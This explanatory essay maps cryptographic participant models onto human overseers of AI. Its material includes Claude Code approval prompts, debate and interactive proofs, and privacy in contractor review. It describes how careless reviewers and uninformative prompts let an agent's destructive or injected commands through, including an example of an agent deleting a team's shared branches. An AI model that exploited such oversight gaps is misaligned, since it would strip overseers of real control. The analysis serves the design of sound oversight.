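# Semi-honest, careless, covert and malicious: cryptographic participant models applied to human overseers of AI

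## Background: cryptographic protocols and human oversight of AI

A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for people or machines that do not trust one another. The rules cover who sends what to whom, in what order, and how the result is determined. Before cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, they must specify how badly a participant may behave, and since the 1980s they have settled on a few standard models. Human oversight of AI also follows protocols. People label training data, approve an AI system's proposed actions, or watch it work, under rules that somebody wrote down or at least had in mind. The cryptographic models might not fit these people, particularly those who mean no harm but aren't paying attention.

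*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a software developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are side copies of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the server that the whole team shares, writes a pattern that matches some of their names, and issues a command to delete those copies. The developer may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Under Claude Code's manual setting, the command appears on the screen and runs only if the developer approves it.

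Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The same post reports stronger evidence from a coding study, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the ordinary command in a prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default replacement for human approval, blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the tool, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

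The designer of such a protocol has to decide what to assume about the person at the keyboard. The prompt is a real safeguard if she reads every command and thinks about it. But if she might do anything at all, including approving whatever will do the most damage, the prompt is worthless and the protocol has to work without her. Neither assumption describes the testers very well, and cryptography is a natural place to look for one in between.

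### Secure computation and the corrupted party

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a joint result from their private inputs without relying on a trusted third party. In a presentation, the cryptographer Serge Fehr gives the example of a secret vote, in which everyone should learn the number of yes and no votes and nothing more.

Three people can do this with simple arithmetic. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and only the last digit of any sum matters. Each voter picks three random digits that add up to their vote, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. Then everyone adds up the three digits they hold and announces the last digit of the total.

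| | Digit for Ana | Digit for Ben | Digit for Carla | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana votes yes | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Ben votes no | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Carla votes yes | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Announced totals | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The announced totals add up to 12, so there were two yes votes. The digits Ana received from her colleagues, 7 and 2, are random, so she can't learn anything from them about how they voted. She can work out that exactly one of her colleagues voted yes, but she would have learned that from any honest count.

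Cryptographers call a participant corrupted when an attacker controls it. They usually assume a single attacker who may control several participants at once, so that the model also covers collusion. Suppose Carla is corrupted and announces 0 instead of 9. The totals now add up to 3, and the three participants record a unanimous yes although Ben voted no.

That is obviously bad, but a proof needs a definition of "bad". The standard definition, which Aumann and Lindell set out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, compares the real protocol with an imaginary ideal world, where everyone gives their input to a trusted third party whom nobody can corrupt, and who computes the result and returns it. Even there, Carla can submit a different vote from the one she holds, and she can look at the result first and then stop the others from getting it, but she can do nothing else. A real protocol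 counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the ideal world. The voting protocol fails this test, because with a trusted third party Ben's no would stand and the count could never go above two.

Put formally, for every efficient attacker A on the real protocol π there must be an efficient attacker S in the ideal world such that, for all inputs x and every set I of corrupted parties,

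IDEAL(f, S, I, x) ≈ REAL(π, A, I, x).

Here f is the function the parties want to compute, each side of the formula stands for everything the attacker and the honest parties output, and ≈ means no efficient test can distinguish the two sides.

If all three voters follow the rules, though, the same protocol works. Its security therefore depends on what a corrupted party may do, which is what the classes specify. A semi-honest party follows every rule but may try to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A covert party is willing to cheat, but a sufficient chance of detection deters it. A malicious party may break the rules in any way. Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert class because protocols that protected against semi-honest parties were efficient but gave weak protection, while those that protected against malicious parties were, at the time, mostly too slow to use.

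The developer who approves commands without reading them fits none of the three classes well. She is not semi-honest, because she skips a step that the safeguard depends on. She probably isn't weighing a gain against the risk of discovery either, as a covert participant would. The malicious class covers her, as it covers everybody, but using it means designing for a saboteur. No established theory extends these classes to people who oversee AI, so any match is an analogy that needs to be justified case by case.

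### Interactive proofs and debate

Ana, Ben and Carla are equals, but an AI system may be far more capable than the person checking it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced a model for this kind of imbalance, the interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little. The two exchange messages, and the verifier, who may toss coins in secret, then accepts or rejects the claim.

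*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) works through a classic example involving two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. If the networks are large, the verifier cannot try every renaming. Instead, it secretly picks one network by a coin toss, scrambles the names of its points, and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different names, the scrambled copy gives no clue to the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2, and twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

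This game has the two properties every interactive proof needs. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Vadhan sets the thresholds at 2/3 for accepting true claims and 1/3 for wrongly accepting false ones, but these numbers are arbitrary, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict can make the probability of either error as small as desired.

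People who worry about powerful AI have good reason to want interactive proofs. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of checking what a powerful AI system has computed when the checker is much weaker. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a model to write legal contracts. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but no company can afford to have an expert read a whole contract for every training example. With an interactive proof, the expert might need to check only a few well-chosen sentences.

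The classical theorems cover claims with an exact mathematical definition, and "this clause is fair" has no such definition. Someone has to judge whether the clause is fair, and the theory has to treat that person as a black box, whose answers can be used but whose reasoning can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once a computation may consult such a box. Theorists have tried several ways around this. Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the kind of computation. Guan and colleagues let the verifier return the AI to a saved earlier state and continue from there, which is impossible with a human witness.

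The best-known way around this problem is to add a second AI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument and nothing about beaches or the weather, which can be enough if each agent attacks the weakest point it can find. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical matter. They also had doubts about the judge, because people tend to favour arguments for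 what they already believe and an honest debater may be unable to change their minds. Later theorists, including Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proved theorems about the game under precise conditions.

### Raters, reviewers and monitors

The person in this kind of debate is a rater whose judgements become training data. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, human raters answer the verifier's questions during training. Once a model is in use, nobody consults a human, and the user trusts the model's output unless the second AI points out a flaw.

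The developer with the delete command is instead a reviewer, who approves or refuses a single output or action before it takes effect. A monitor watches a system that is already running and steps in when something looks wrong. The same person can move from one role to another. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default let a classifier decide on most risky commands for users on several of its paid plans. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the developer becomes more like a monitor. One motive was lack of time, because reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

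The damage carelessness does depends on the job. A rater's wrong label can affect how the system behaves in thousands of later cases, while a reviewer's lapse lets one action through. A monitor's lapse may be the hardest to study afterwards, because a failure to intervene often leaves no recorded action to examine.

### Oracle or verifier

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish two roles that theorists have given the human. In formal work on debate, the human is a black-box oracle whose answers define what is correct, and the verifier is a separate, efficient algorithm that consults the human a few times. Zhang and colleagues instead make the human the verifier. In their running example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and an organiser tests the claim by drawing requirements at random and comparing the entries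 with the records. Whether two sessions overlap is a fact that does not depend on her answer, so she can misread the times and be wrong.

If a person serves as an oracle whose answers define what is correct, a careless answer cannot be incorrect, and even a flawless protocol will deliver what a careless person would have said. A theorist who wants to describe an oracle's errors therefore needs a further standard, such as what the same person would say after careful thought. Chen and colleagues come close to this when they call human judgement "already error-prone" and require that the final result stay the same if a small share of the answers change. A protocol with a human verifier already has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the person's answers.

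Real oversight tends to mix questions about what the overseer wants with questions of fact. With one click, the developer answers whether she wanted those old copies gone and whether the pattern also matches a copy that a colleague is still working on. Only she can settle the first question, but the second is a matter of fact, which she can check and get wrong.

A person who gets such checks wrong is an unusual case for cryptographers, who normally trust the side doing the checking. Goldwasser and colleagues require soundness to hold against every possible prover, but they define the verifier as one fixed program that runs exactly as written. They remark that the verifier need not trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses. Cryptographers do study verifiers that break the rules, but they worry that such a verifier will steal the prover's secrets, not that it will reach the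 wrong verdict. Vadhan explains that soundness protects the verifier from the prover, and that zero knowledge, the property that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, protects the prover from the verifier.

Secure multiparty computation does not protect a careless overseer either. Its guarantees cover only the honest parties. Anyone who departs from the rules counts as corrupted, and the definition does not limit what corrupted parties may lose. A careless overseer who breaks the protocol therefore loses its guarantees, even though the protocol ought to protect that person.

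Suppose the verifier in the game with the two networks gets lazy, stops tossing the coin and sends a scrambled copy of the first network every time. A prover who notices can answer "the first one" twenty times in a row and get a false claim accepted, while the verifier still believes the chance of this was one in a million.

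## Semi-honest overseers: people who follow the rules but see too much

In cryptography, a semi-honest participant follows every rule, which includes using their real input and properly random coins. A person who skips the coin tosses in that game, or picks the "random" network out of habit, is therefore not semi-honest, even if she means no harm.

### The exact definition

A party's view consists of its input, its coin tosses and the messages it receives while the protocol runs. A protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if a program could produce a convincing copy of each party's view from that party's input and output alone. The party could then work out from the copy anything it can work out from the real messages, so it learns nothing from the messages that it couldn't have learned from its input and output.

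Take two parties with inputs x and y, who should receive the results f₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y). There must be an efficient program S₁, a simulator, such that for all x and y

S₁(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y),

and a matching program S₂ for the other party. The definition also has a correctness condition: when both parties follow the protocol, the chance of a wrong result must be negligible.

In the secret vote, Ana votes yes and learns that there were two yes votes. A simulator given only these two facts picks three digits for her whose sum ends in 1, say 3, 3 and 5. She keeps the first 3. The simulator invents 6 and 0 as the digits she receives, which brings her total to 9, and invents 4 as Ben's announcement. Carla must then announce 9, because 9 + 4 + 9 = 22, which ends in 2. Real votes produce each such record with exactly the same probability as the simulator does, so Ana can't learn anything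 about her colleagues from her real record beyond the count.

The definition has to be stricter when the result is random. Suppose two auditors should each get an independent random sample of an AI system's decisions, but a faulty protocol gives both the same sample. A simulator can still reproduce each auditor's view, even though each now knows what the other is checking. The full definition rules out this protocol because it compares the simulated view together with everyone's results.

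Aumann and Lindell write that the semi-honest class mainly models inadvertent leakage, and that it suits only parties who essentially trust each other. The risk in this model is that people learn information they should not have, since nobody tries to falsify the result.

### Why carelessness is not semi-honesty

The definition alone is enough to show that a careless overseer falls outside the class:

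1. A semi-honest party performs every step that the protocol prescribes.
2. An oversight protocol prescribes acts of judgement, such as reading a command and comparing it with the request.
3. A careless overseer leaves out some of these acts or botches them.

So she is not semi-honest. The correctness condition applies only when everyone follows the rules, and it promises nothing about her verdicts.

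A theorist could class the developer as semi-honest by arguing that the protocol requires only her click, but would then have to give up any claim that her verdict is right. Software can register only that she clicked, so perhaps her judgement isn't part of the protocol and merely determines her input. On this reading she follows the rules perfectly, and semi-honest security applies to her. But correctness then means only that the system responds correctly to the clicks it gets. She clicked "approve" and the command ran, so the deletion of her colleagues' branches doesn't count as an error.

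A developer who reads the command attentively but still misunderstands it is harder to classify. She has complied if the rule is "read the command", but not if it is "refuse dangerous commands". Cryptographers rarely face this problem, because each step of their protocols is an exact instruction to a machine.

People also use "semi-honest" loosely to mean "well-meaning". This is harmless in conversation but not in a proof, because some hard problems become trivial once all parties are semi-honest. For example, if two semi-honest people who distrust each other want to toss a fair coin, one of them can toss it and announce the result. It's just as easy to design a provably correct safeguard for the coding agent, in which the reviewer reads each command and refuses the dangerous ones. The proof takes one line, since a semi-honest reviewer follows the rule by definition. A manager who confuses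 the two terms would conclude that the safeguard works for any staff without bad intentions. The professional testers in Anthropic's study presumably had no bad intentions, yet most of them approved the dangerous command.

### Contractors who read private conversations

The semi-honest class better fits overseers who do their job properly and read other people's secrets because the job requires it.

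OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes the work, drawing on leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox's publication that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary of the user's "memories" can appear above the prompt, sometimes showing what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live.

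In the cryptographic sense, this is a leak only if the contractor sees something beyond her assigned input and output, and somebody has to decide first what those should be. If her input is the whole conversation, nothing in it can be a leak, however intimate. OpenAI's stated intention suggests that she should get the conversation without the personal information.

Now suppose that two users send the same message, each signed with a different unusual surname, and the filter misses both names. A simulator would have to reproduce the contractor's screen from a text in which the name is blank. That text is identical for both users, but the real screens show different surnames, so no simulator can work for both. The protocol fails even if every contractor is obedient and incurious, because the definition concerns what anyone could work out from a contractor's view.

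The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies before it passes on their data, and that the duty doesn't depend on whether the recipient could identify them. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI had to inform users at the time it collected their conversations, so even perfect redaction would not have removed the obligation. When Cox's publication asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

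According to Constantin, Anthropic, like OpenAI, has people review some chats. It does this for users who opt in, after removing account identifiers. Constantin also reports that Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

### Workers who label video from smart glasses

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that workers in Kenya were labelling recordings from Meta's smart glasses to train the company's AI. The workers had seen credit card numbers and people undressing and using the toilet. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them said (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). One pair of glasses, left on a bedside table, recorded a partner who had never consented.

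Meta answered that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, that its privacy policy mentions this, and that it filters the data first. Users sued in California in March. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that their complaint alleges some workers saw identifiable faces despite the filtering, and that they extended the case to bystanders in August. Meta disputes the allegations. The human review is therefore well established, but the evidence for how badly the filter failed consists of what workers told journalists and claims that no court has yet decided.

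The cryptographic definition doesn't protect the bystanders either, because it covers only the parties' inputs and the partner in the bedroom isn't a party. The recording is part of the wearer's input, so if the wearer agrees to share it, the protocol delivers it as intended. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, sees the same gap in privacy law, which in his view protects the wearers of the glasses but not the people they film.

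British and Irish regulators wrote to Meta with questions in March (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*). Meta then ended its contract with the workers' employer, the outsourcing company Sama, and 1,108 people lost their jobs at six days' notice (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*). By November Sama was going out of business (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). None of this could make the workers forget what they had seen. Cryptographers assume that an attacker gets everything in a corrupted party's view, so they try to keep secrets out of that view rather than rely on contracts and confidentiality clauses, which apply only after the leak.

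### Redaction, splitting and summaries

The most common remedy is to redact the record before anyone reads it. OpenAI uses a small AI model called Privacy Filter, which looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the model's documentation, OpenAI (2026) warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity. It can miss initials, regional naming conventions, and uncommon names, which usually identify a person most easily. It may also do worse on text that isn't in English.

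A lot of private information fits none of the eight categories. OpenAI's announcement of the filter included an example business email with the names, the launch date and the project number masked. The reader can still see that the company has revised its timeline for a product launch in the second quarter, which a competitor might like to know. Illness isn't one of the categories either. A user who describes a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job may be easy to identify without a name.

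Operators can set the filter to mask more, but reviewers' verdicts may then be less accurate. Suppose a parent gives a child's date of birth and asks the chatbot how much of a medicine is safe. The filter masks the date, as it should, and the contractor can no longer tell whether the chatbot recommended the right dose. According to OpenAI's documentation, excessive redaction can remove context that a reviewer needs. Without that context, even a conscientious reviewer will make mistakes.

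Another remedy is to split each record among several reviewers so that nobody sees all of it. This protects less than the way Ana, Ben and Carla divide their votes, where each digit is random and reveals nothing by itself, because a single page of a conversation can reveal a great deal. If an organiser divided a conversation into truly random pieces, no reviewer could learn anything from her piece, so she couldn't judge it either. Splitting also fails if the reviewers share what they have seen.

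Showing each overseer only part of the material may also make the verdicts worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A contractor who sees one page of a chat is in much the same position, although the experiments were not about privacy.

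An automated summary could in principle hide the most, since the reviewer would never see the user's words. But the memory summaries in OpenAI's project themselves give away where somebody may live. The reviewer is also supposed to judge what the chatbot actually said, and with a summary she has to trust another program to report it fairly. If that program leaves out the sentence with the mistake, she will approve the reply however carefully she reads.

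### Honest-verifier zero knowledge

An AI system may also have information to protect, such as confidential documents it consulted for an answer. Zero knowledge protects such secrets from any verifier. Honest-verifier zero knowledge is a weaker version that protects them only if the verifier follows its program, as a semi-honest participant does.

The game with the two networks has the weaker property. When the networks differ, a verifier who follows the rules already knows what the prover will answer. A simulator can therefore produce the whole exchange without a prover by tossing the coin, scrambling the corresponding network and writing down the toss as the prover's reply.

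A verifier who breaks the rules could learn more. If she has found a third network and sends that to the prover instead, the reply may tell her which of the two original networks matches it. For large networks, she might never have worked that out alone. The lazy verifier who always sends a copy of the first network also breaks the rules. She learns nothing, because she knows the answer in advance, but her carelessness destroys soundness.

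In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues ask whether this kind of privacy survives when a review stops early. In their protocol, the review ends when enough checks have passed, when one fails, or when the agreed number of rounds runs out. Since when the review stops depends on the replies, the stopping time could in principle reveal something about the AI's private information.

Their proof compares the real reviewer with an imaginary one who asks the same questions up to the point where the real one stops, then continues by a fixed rule. Suppose a simulator, Sim, can produce convincing records of the longer review without the AI's private information. Let F be an efficient procedure that uses only the contents of a long record to cut it off where the real reviewer would have stopped. Then applying F to Sim's records produces convincing records of the shorter review. If a test could distinguish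 these from real short records, anyone could distinguish real long records from simulated ones by shortening them with F and applying the test, which contradicts the assumption about Sim.

So stopping early doesn't create a leak, but the theorem can't make a leaky conversation private. It applies when the claim is true, the AI is honest and the reviewer follows the rules. Zhang and colleagues did not build a simulator for conversations where a language model's replies depend on private information, and they note that even the pattern of its failures to answer might depend on that information. In their conference schedule example, the property holds trivially because the AI knows nothing that the organiser couldn't work out from the records.

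The theorem covers a reviewer who stops when the rule tells her to. A reviewer who stops because she is tired breaks the rule, but the same reasoning should apply to her, provided that her tiredness depends on nothing about the AI's secrets beyond what is already in the record. She has only a shortened version of a record that was safe in full, so stopping early threatens the verdict but not the AI's privacy.

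### The fail-stop party

Cryptographers call a party fail-stop if it follows every rule but may quit at any moment. Suppose that in the secret vote Ana announces 3, Ben announces 0, and Carla leaves without announcing her own total, which is 9. Only Carla can then work out that there were two yes votes.

Aumann and Lindell's ideal world allows for this. If the attacker stops the protocol after seeing its own result, the honest parties receive a special symbol, ⊥, instead of theirs. A protocol secure in this sense can't guarantee that everyone gets an answer, but the honest parties know when they have none, and they don't mistake a wrong answer for the right one.

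Among the classical models, the fail-stop party is closest to an overseer who gives up. The designer can decide in advance how to treat her silence. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reject the claim if the rounds run out without a verdict. Claude Code's manual setting works similarly, so a developer who steps away delays the work without endangering the shared branches.

Monitors are harder to handle, because a monitor who sees nothing wrong is also silent. The designer could require a regular signal from the monitor, like the pedal some train drivers have to keep pressing, but a person can learn to press a pedal without thinking.

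The same is true of an approval button. The developer who gives up reading commands often keeps clicking "approve", and her clicks look the same as those of someone who has read them.

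## Careless overseers: error as departure from the protocol

Online banks had this problem long before AI agents did. A bank can display a payment on a customer's phone and wait for her to press OK, but it can't tell whether she looked at the amount. Security researchers therefore began to analyse protocols together with the people who use them. Carl Ellison called this combination a ceremony, which includes the protocol and everything that normally falls outside it, such as screens, conversations, and the cards or tickets people hand to each other. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2007) quotes his warning that "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure."

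The usual tools for checking protocols do not model careless people, such as a customer who presses OK without looking. As Sempreboni and Viganò (2020) point out in *X-Men*, these tools assume an attacker who may do anything in their power, and treat everyone else, human or computer, as a process that follows its instructions exactly.

### Slips and rules

In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) presented what they describe as the first formal model of human error in this field. They define a human error as any deviation of a person from her role specification, which lists what she should send and receive, and in what order. The definition doesn't depend on her intentions or reasons, so a tired developer, one who never understood the prompt and one who has taken a bribe all make the same error if they approve a command without reading it.

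Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues do consider motive in *What Are the Threats?* (2019). They distinguish an error, which the person didn't want to make, from a choice, which is deliberate and made for somebody's profit. In one of their examples, a Danish ticket inspector should scan the code on each passenger's phone but only glances at the screen, so a passenger with a fake app that looks like a real ticket can travel free. They classify the inspector's shortcut as a choice, like the passenger's fraud, although the inspector probably gains only a little time. An employer deciding between training and a penalty would want to know the motive. But the fake ticket passes either way, so Basin and colleagues can ignore motive when they ask whether a protocol is secure.

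They compare people by the runs of the protocol that each makes possible. The record of one run is a trace. Let T(H) be the set of all traces that can occur when a person of kind H takes part. An infallible person never deviates and allows the fewest traces. An untrained person, who doesn't know the protocol and may do anything, including whatever an attacker tells her, allows the most. Everyone else lies in between:

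T(infallible) ⊆ T(H) ⊆ T(untrained).

This ordering is useful because a security property is a claim about every trace, for example that the bank never accepts a payment the customer didn't send. A claim that is true of every trace in a set is also true of every trace in a subset, so a proof for one kind of person also holds for everyone below her in the ordering. If one of her traces violates the property, the property also fails for everyone above her. Ranking people by experience or conscientiousness would not allow these inferences. The ordering is only partial. For example, if one person may skip a check and another may reveal a password, neither person's set of traces contains the other's, so the two can't be ranked.

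An analyst can model people who fall between infallible and untrained in two ways. The skilled human model starts with an infallible person and allows her a fixed number of slips. She knows what to do but may, for instance, skip a check through inattention. The rule-based human model starts with an untrained person and gives her a few simple rules. She doesn't know the steps of the protocol, but she follows rules such as never typing her password into anything except her own phone.

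Basin and colleagues work out only the rule-based approach in detail, with four kinds of rule. A rule can forbid a person to reveal a certain kind of information, allow her to reveal it only to one designated recipient over a confidential channel, forbid her to accept it from others, or require her always to compare it with what she already knows. These rules apply at every moment, so they are easier to remember than a sequence of steps. The rule-based human in the model never misapplies them, although real people do.

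An experienced developer whose attention wanders resembles the skilled human, and a new contractor with a page of instructions resembles the rule-based one. Basin and colleagues concede that most people fit neither type neatly. A combined model would be more realistic but would greatly increase the number of behaviours to check.

### The OK button

The main example is MP-Auth, a protocol for people whose computers may be infected. The attacker controls the customer's computer but not her personal device, such as a phone. To log in, she types her password on the phone, which encrypts it for the bank. An untrained customer might type it on the computer, where the attacker can read it, but following the rule about passwords is enough to prevent this.

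Payments are harder to protect. After the login, the phone and the bank share a secret key k, and the protocol continues as follows:

1. The customer enters a payment m on her computer, say €80 to a plumber.
2. The computer forwards m to the bank.
3. The bank picks a fresh random number r, encrypts m and r with k, and sends the result through the computer to the phone.
4. The phone decrypts the message and displays m.
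5. The customer presses OK if this is the payment she entered.
6. The phone computes f(m, r), where f is a hash function, encrypts the result with k and sends it back through the computer.
7. The bank checks the reply and accepts m as the customer's payment.

The goal is message authentication, meaning that whenever the bank accepts m as the customer's, she must have sent m earlier. Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks, proves this for an infallible customer, but for an untrained customer it finds an attack that doesn't require breaking any encryption. In step 2 the infected computer asks the bank to pay the attacker €5,000. The bank encrypts the request, the phone displays it correctly, the customer presses OK without reading it, and the bank accepts the request as hers.

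None of the four kinds of rule prevents this while leaving the protocol usable. The rule to compare payments doesn't apply, because in this trace the customer never takes in what the display shows. A rule to press OK only on her own phone doesn't help, because that is where she presses it. A rule never to press OK would stop the attack, but it would also stop every genuine payment. Basin and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring that at least one trace end with a properly accepted payment. A reviewer who refused every command would fail the same requirement.

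Their repair changes steps 4 and 5. The phone now displays the payment with a fresh random code, and the customer has to type the code instead of pressing OK. She can't learn the code without looking at the display. In the model, looking at the display also gives her the payment details, so the rule to compare them with her own note applies.

| Kind of customer | OK button | Verification code |
|---|---|---|
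| Infallible | Secure | Secure |
| Rule-based, always compares a payment she is shown with her own note | Not secure | Secure |
| Untrained | Not secure | Not secure |

The code therefore helps a customer who would compare the payment if she looked, but who might not look. The infallible customer doesn't need it, and it doesn't help the untrained customer, who copies it and ignores the payment next to it. Basin and colleagues don't analyse the skilled human here, but the effect of one slip is easy to work out. The code stops her from confirming a payment without looking at the screen, but she can still look and forget to compare. Even this is a little optimistic, because the model treats the code and the payment as one message that she either takes in or ignores as a whole, whereas a real customer can read only the digits.

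Of the six protocols they compared, only Phoolproof, which they extended to cover payments, achieves message authentication with an untrained customer. She enters the payment on her phone, which signs it, so the infected computer can't alter it and she has no check to skip. Message authentication guarantees only that the payment came from her, so it still holds if a fraudster calls and talks her into entering one.

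### From a payment to an approval prompt

Applying Basin and colleagues' example to an AI agent is an analogy, since they did not consider such agents. In this analogy, the agent is the infected computer, because it may have misunderstood the developer or picked up malicious instructions from a file. The program that displays the prompt is the phone, and the machine that runs the commands is the bank. The attack carries over directly if the developer is untrained. The agent proposes to delete the shared branches, the prompt shows the command correctly, she clicks "approve" without reading, and the machine runs the command as if she had wanted it.

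The comparison step carries over less well. The customer has a note of her payment and only needs to check whether the name and amount match. The developer asked the agent to clean up old branches, and she sees a pattern and a delete command. She has nothing of the same kind to compare the command with, so she has to work out what it would do and then decide whether she wants that.

Most prompts give her little help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of those in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports and gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering",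 where the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out. The equivalent in the banking example would be an infected phone, a possibility that Basin and colleagues exclude.

A designer who wants to add something like the verification code has to decide what counts as forced reading. A reasonable test is whether the developer must supply something that appears only on the screen, changes every time, and can't be found without reading the part that matters. A random code meets the first two conditions but not the third. The program picks it independently of the command, so the developer can copy "4172" without knowing whether the line above it lists the branches or deletes them.

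The prompt could instead have her enter how many branches the command would delete and where they are. To answer "eleven, on the shared server", she has to look this up, unless she gets the agent to answer for her. Even so, she might type the correct answer without noticing that the command would delete shared branches when she only wanted to clean up her own machine.

A better design might ask the developer which machine she wants to clean up before showing her the command. The program would then compare her answer with the command and block a mismatch. Like Phoolproof, this takes the comparison away from the person who might skip it. But it works only for questions the designer thought of in advance, and a developer who has to specify everything beforehand gets little benefit from an agent.

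*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests additional confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. Whether this helps depends on the reviewer. If a skilled reviewer makes at most k slips, and each slip defeats one check, then k + 1 separate checks will stop a dangerous command. For an untrained reviewer, extra checks only mean more clicking. But real reviewers have no fixed limit on slips, and someone too tired to read the first prompt probably won't read the second.

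### When two people fail together

A safeguard can withstand either of two people's failings alone but fail when both occur together. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann studied such combinations in Danish supermarkets, where a machine takes back empty bottles and prints a voucher that a cashier exchanges for money (*Modelling Human Threats in Socio-Technical Systems*, 2022).

They describe four kinds of threatening behaviour. A chatty person reveals information and a cocky person gives away objects. A receipt forger prints receipts from information she has, and an object forger makes copies of objects. Each kind may be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. These form a lattice, ordered by which combinations contain which others. If a property holds against one combination, it also holds against every combination contained in it, and if it fails, it also fails against every combination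 that contains it. Testing the pair "chatty and cocky", for example, settles four of the sixteen cases whatever the result. The aim is to find the largest combinations a system can withstand.

In the Kvickly and Coop shops, all vouchers of the same value from one shop carried the same barcode. Bella and colleagues asked whether cashiers would pay out only on vouchers that a machine had issued. In their model, neither receipt forgers alone nor chatty and cocky customers alone can break this property. A forger together with either kind of customer can, because one genuine barcode is enough to print any number of vouchers. The Netto shops gave each voucher its own number, and in that model the property holds even when all four behaviours are combined. Bella and colleagues inferred how the machines worked from the vouchers and from observation, so these results apply to their models and may not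 match the real shops exactly.

Forging vouchers is not carelessness, but the method works with any list of departures from a protocol. For reviewers of AI, the list could include approving without reading and relying on a colleague's approval. Suppose two people must approve every dangerous command. If the first approves without reading, the second can still catch a problem. If the second relies on the first, the safeguard still works as long as the first has read the command. But if both happen, the command is approved without anyone having read it.

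Bella and colleagues fixed the bottle scheme by having the machine check an electronic proof of purchase and pay the customer directly. With this change, all five properties they tested hold against all four behaviours, partly because there is no longer a cashier. They note that the machine could now track what customers drink. Removing the person is also the obvious fix for a careless reviewer, but it works only if something else can supply the reviewer's judgement.

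### Mutations and an AI receptionist

Sempreboni and Viganò's tool, X-Men, takes a description of a ceremony's intended behaviour and generates "mutations" in which the person skips an action, replaces one message with another or adds an action. It then adjusts the other participants so that they respond to the mistake, and passes each altered version to Tamarin. In one example, a passenger on the London Underground touches in with one card and touches out with another. The system records two incomplete journeys and overcharges the passenger, although no attacker is involved.

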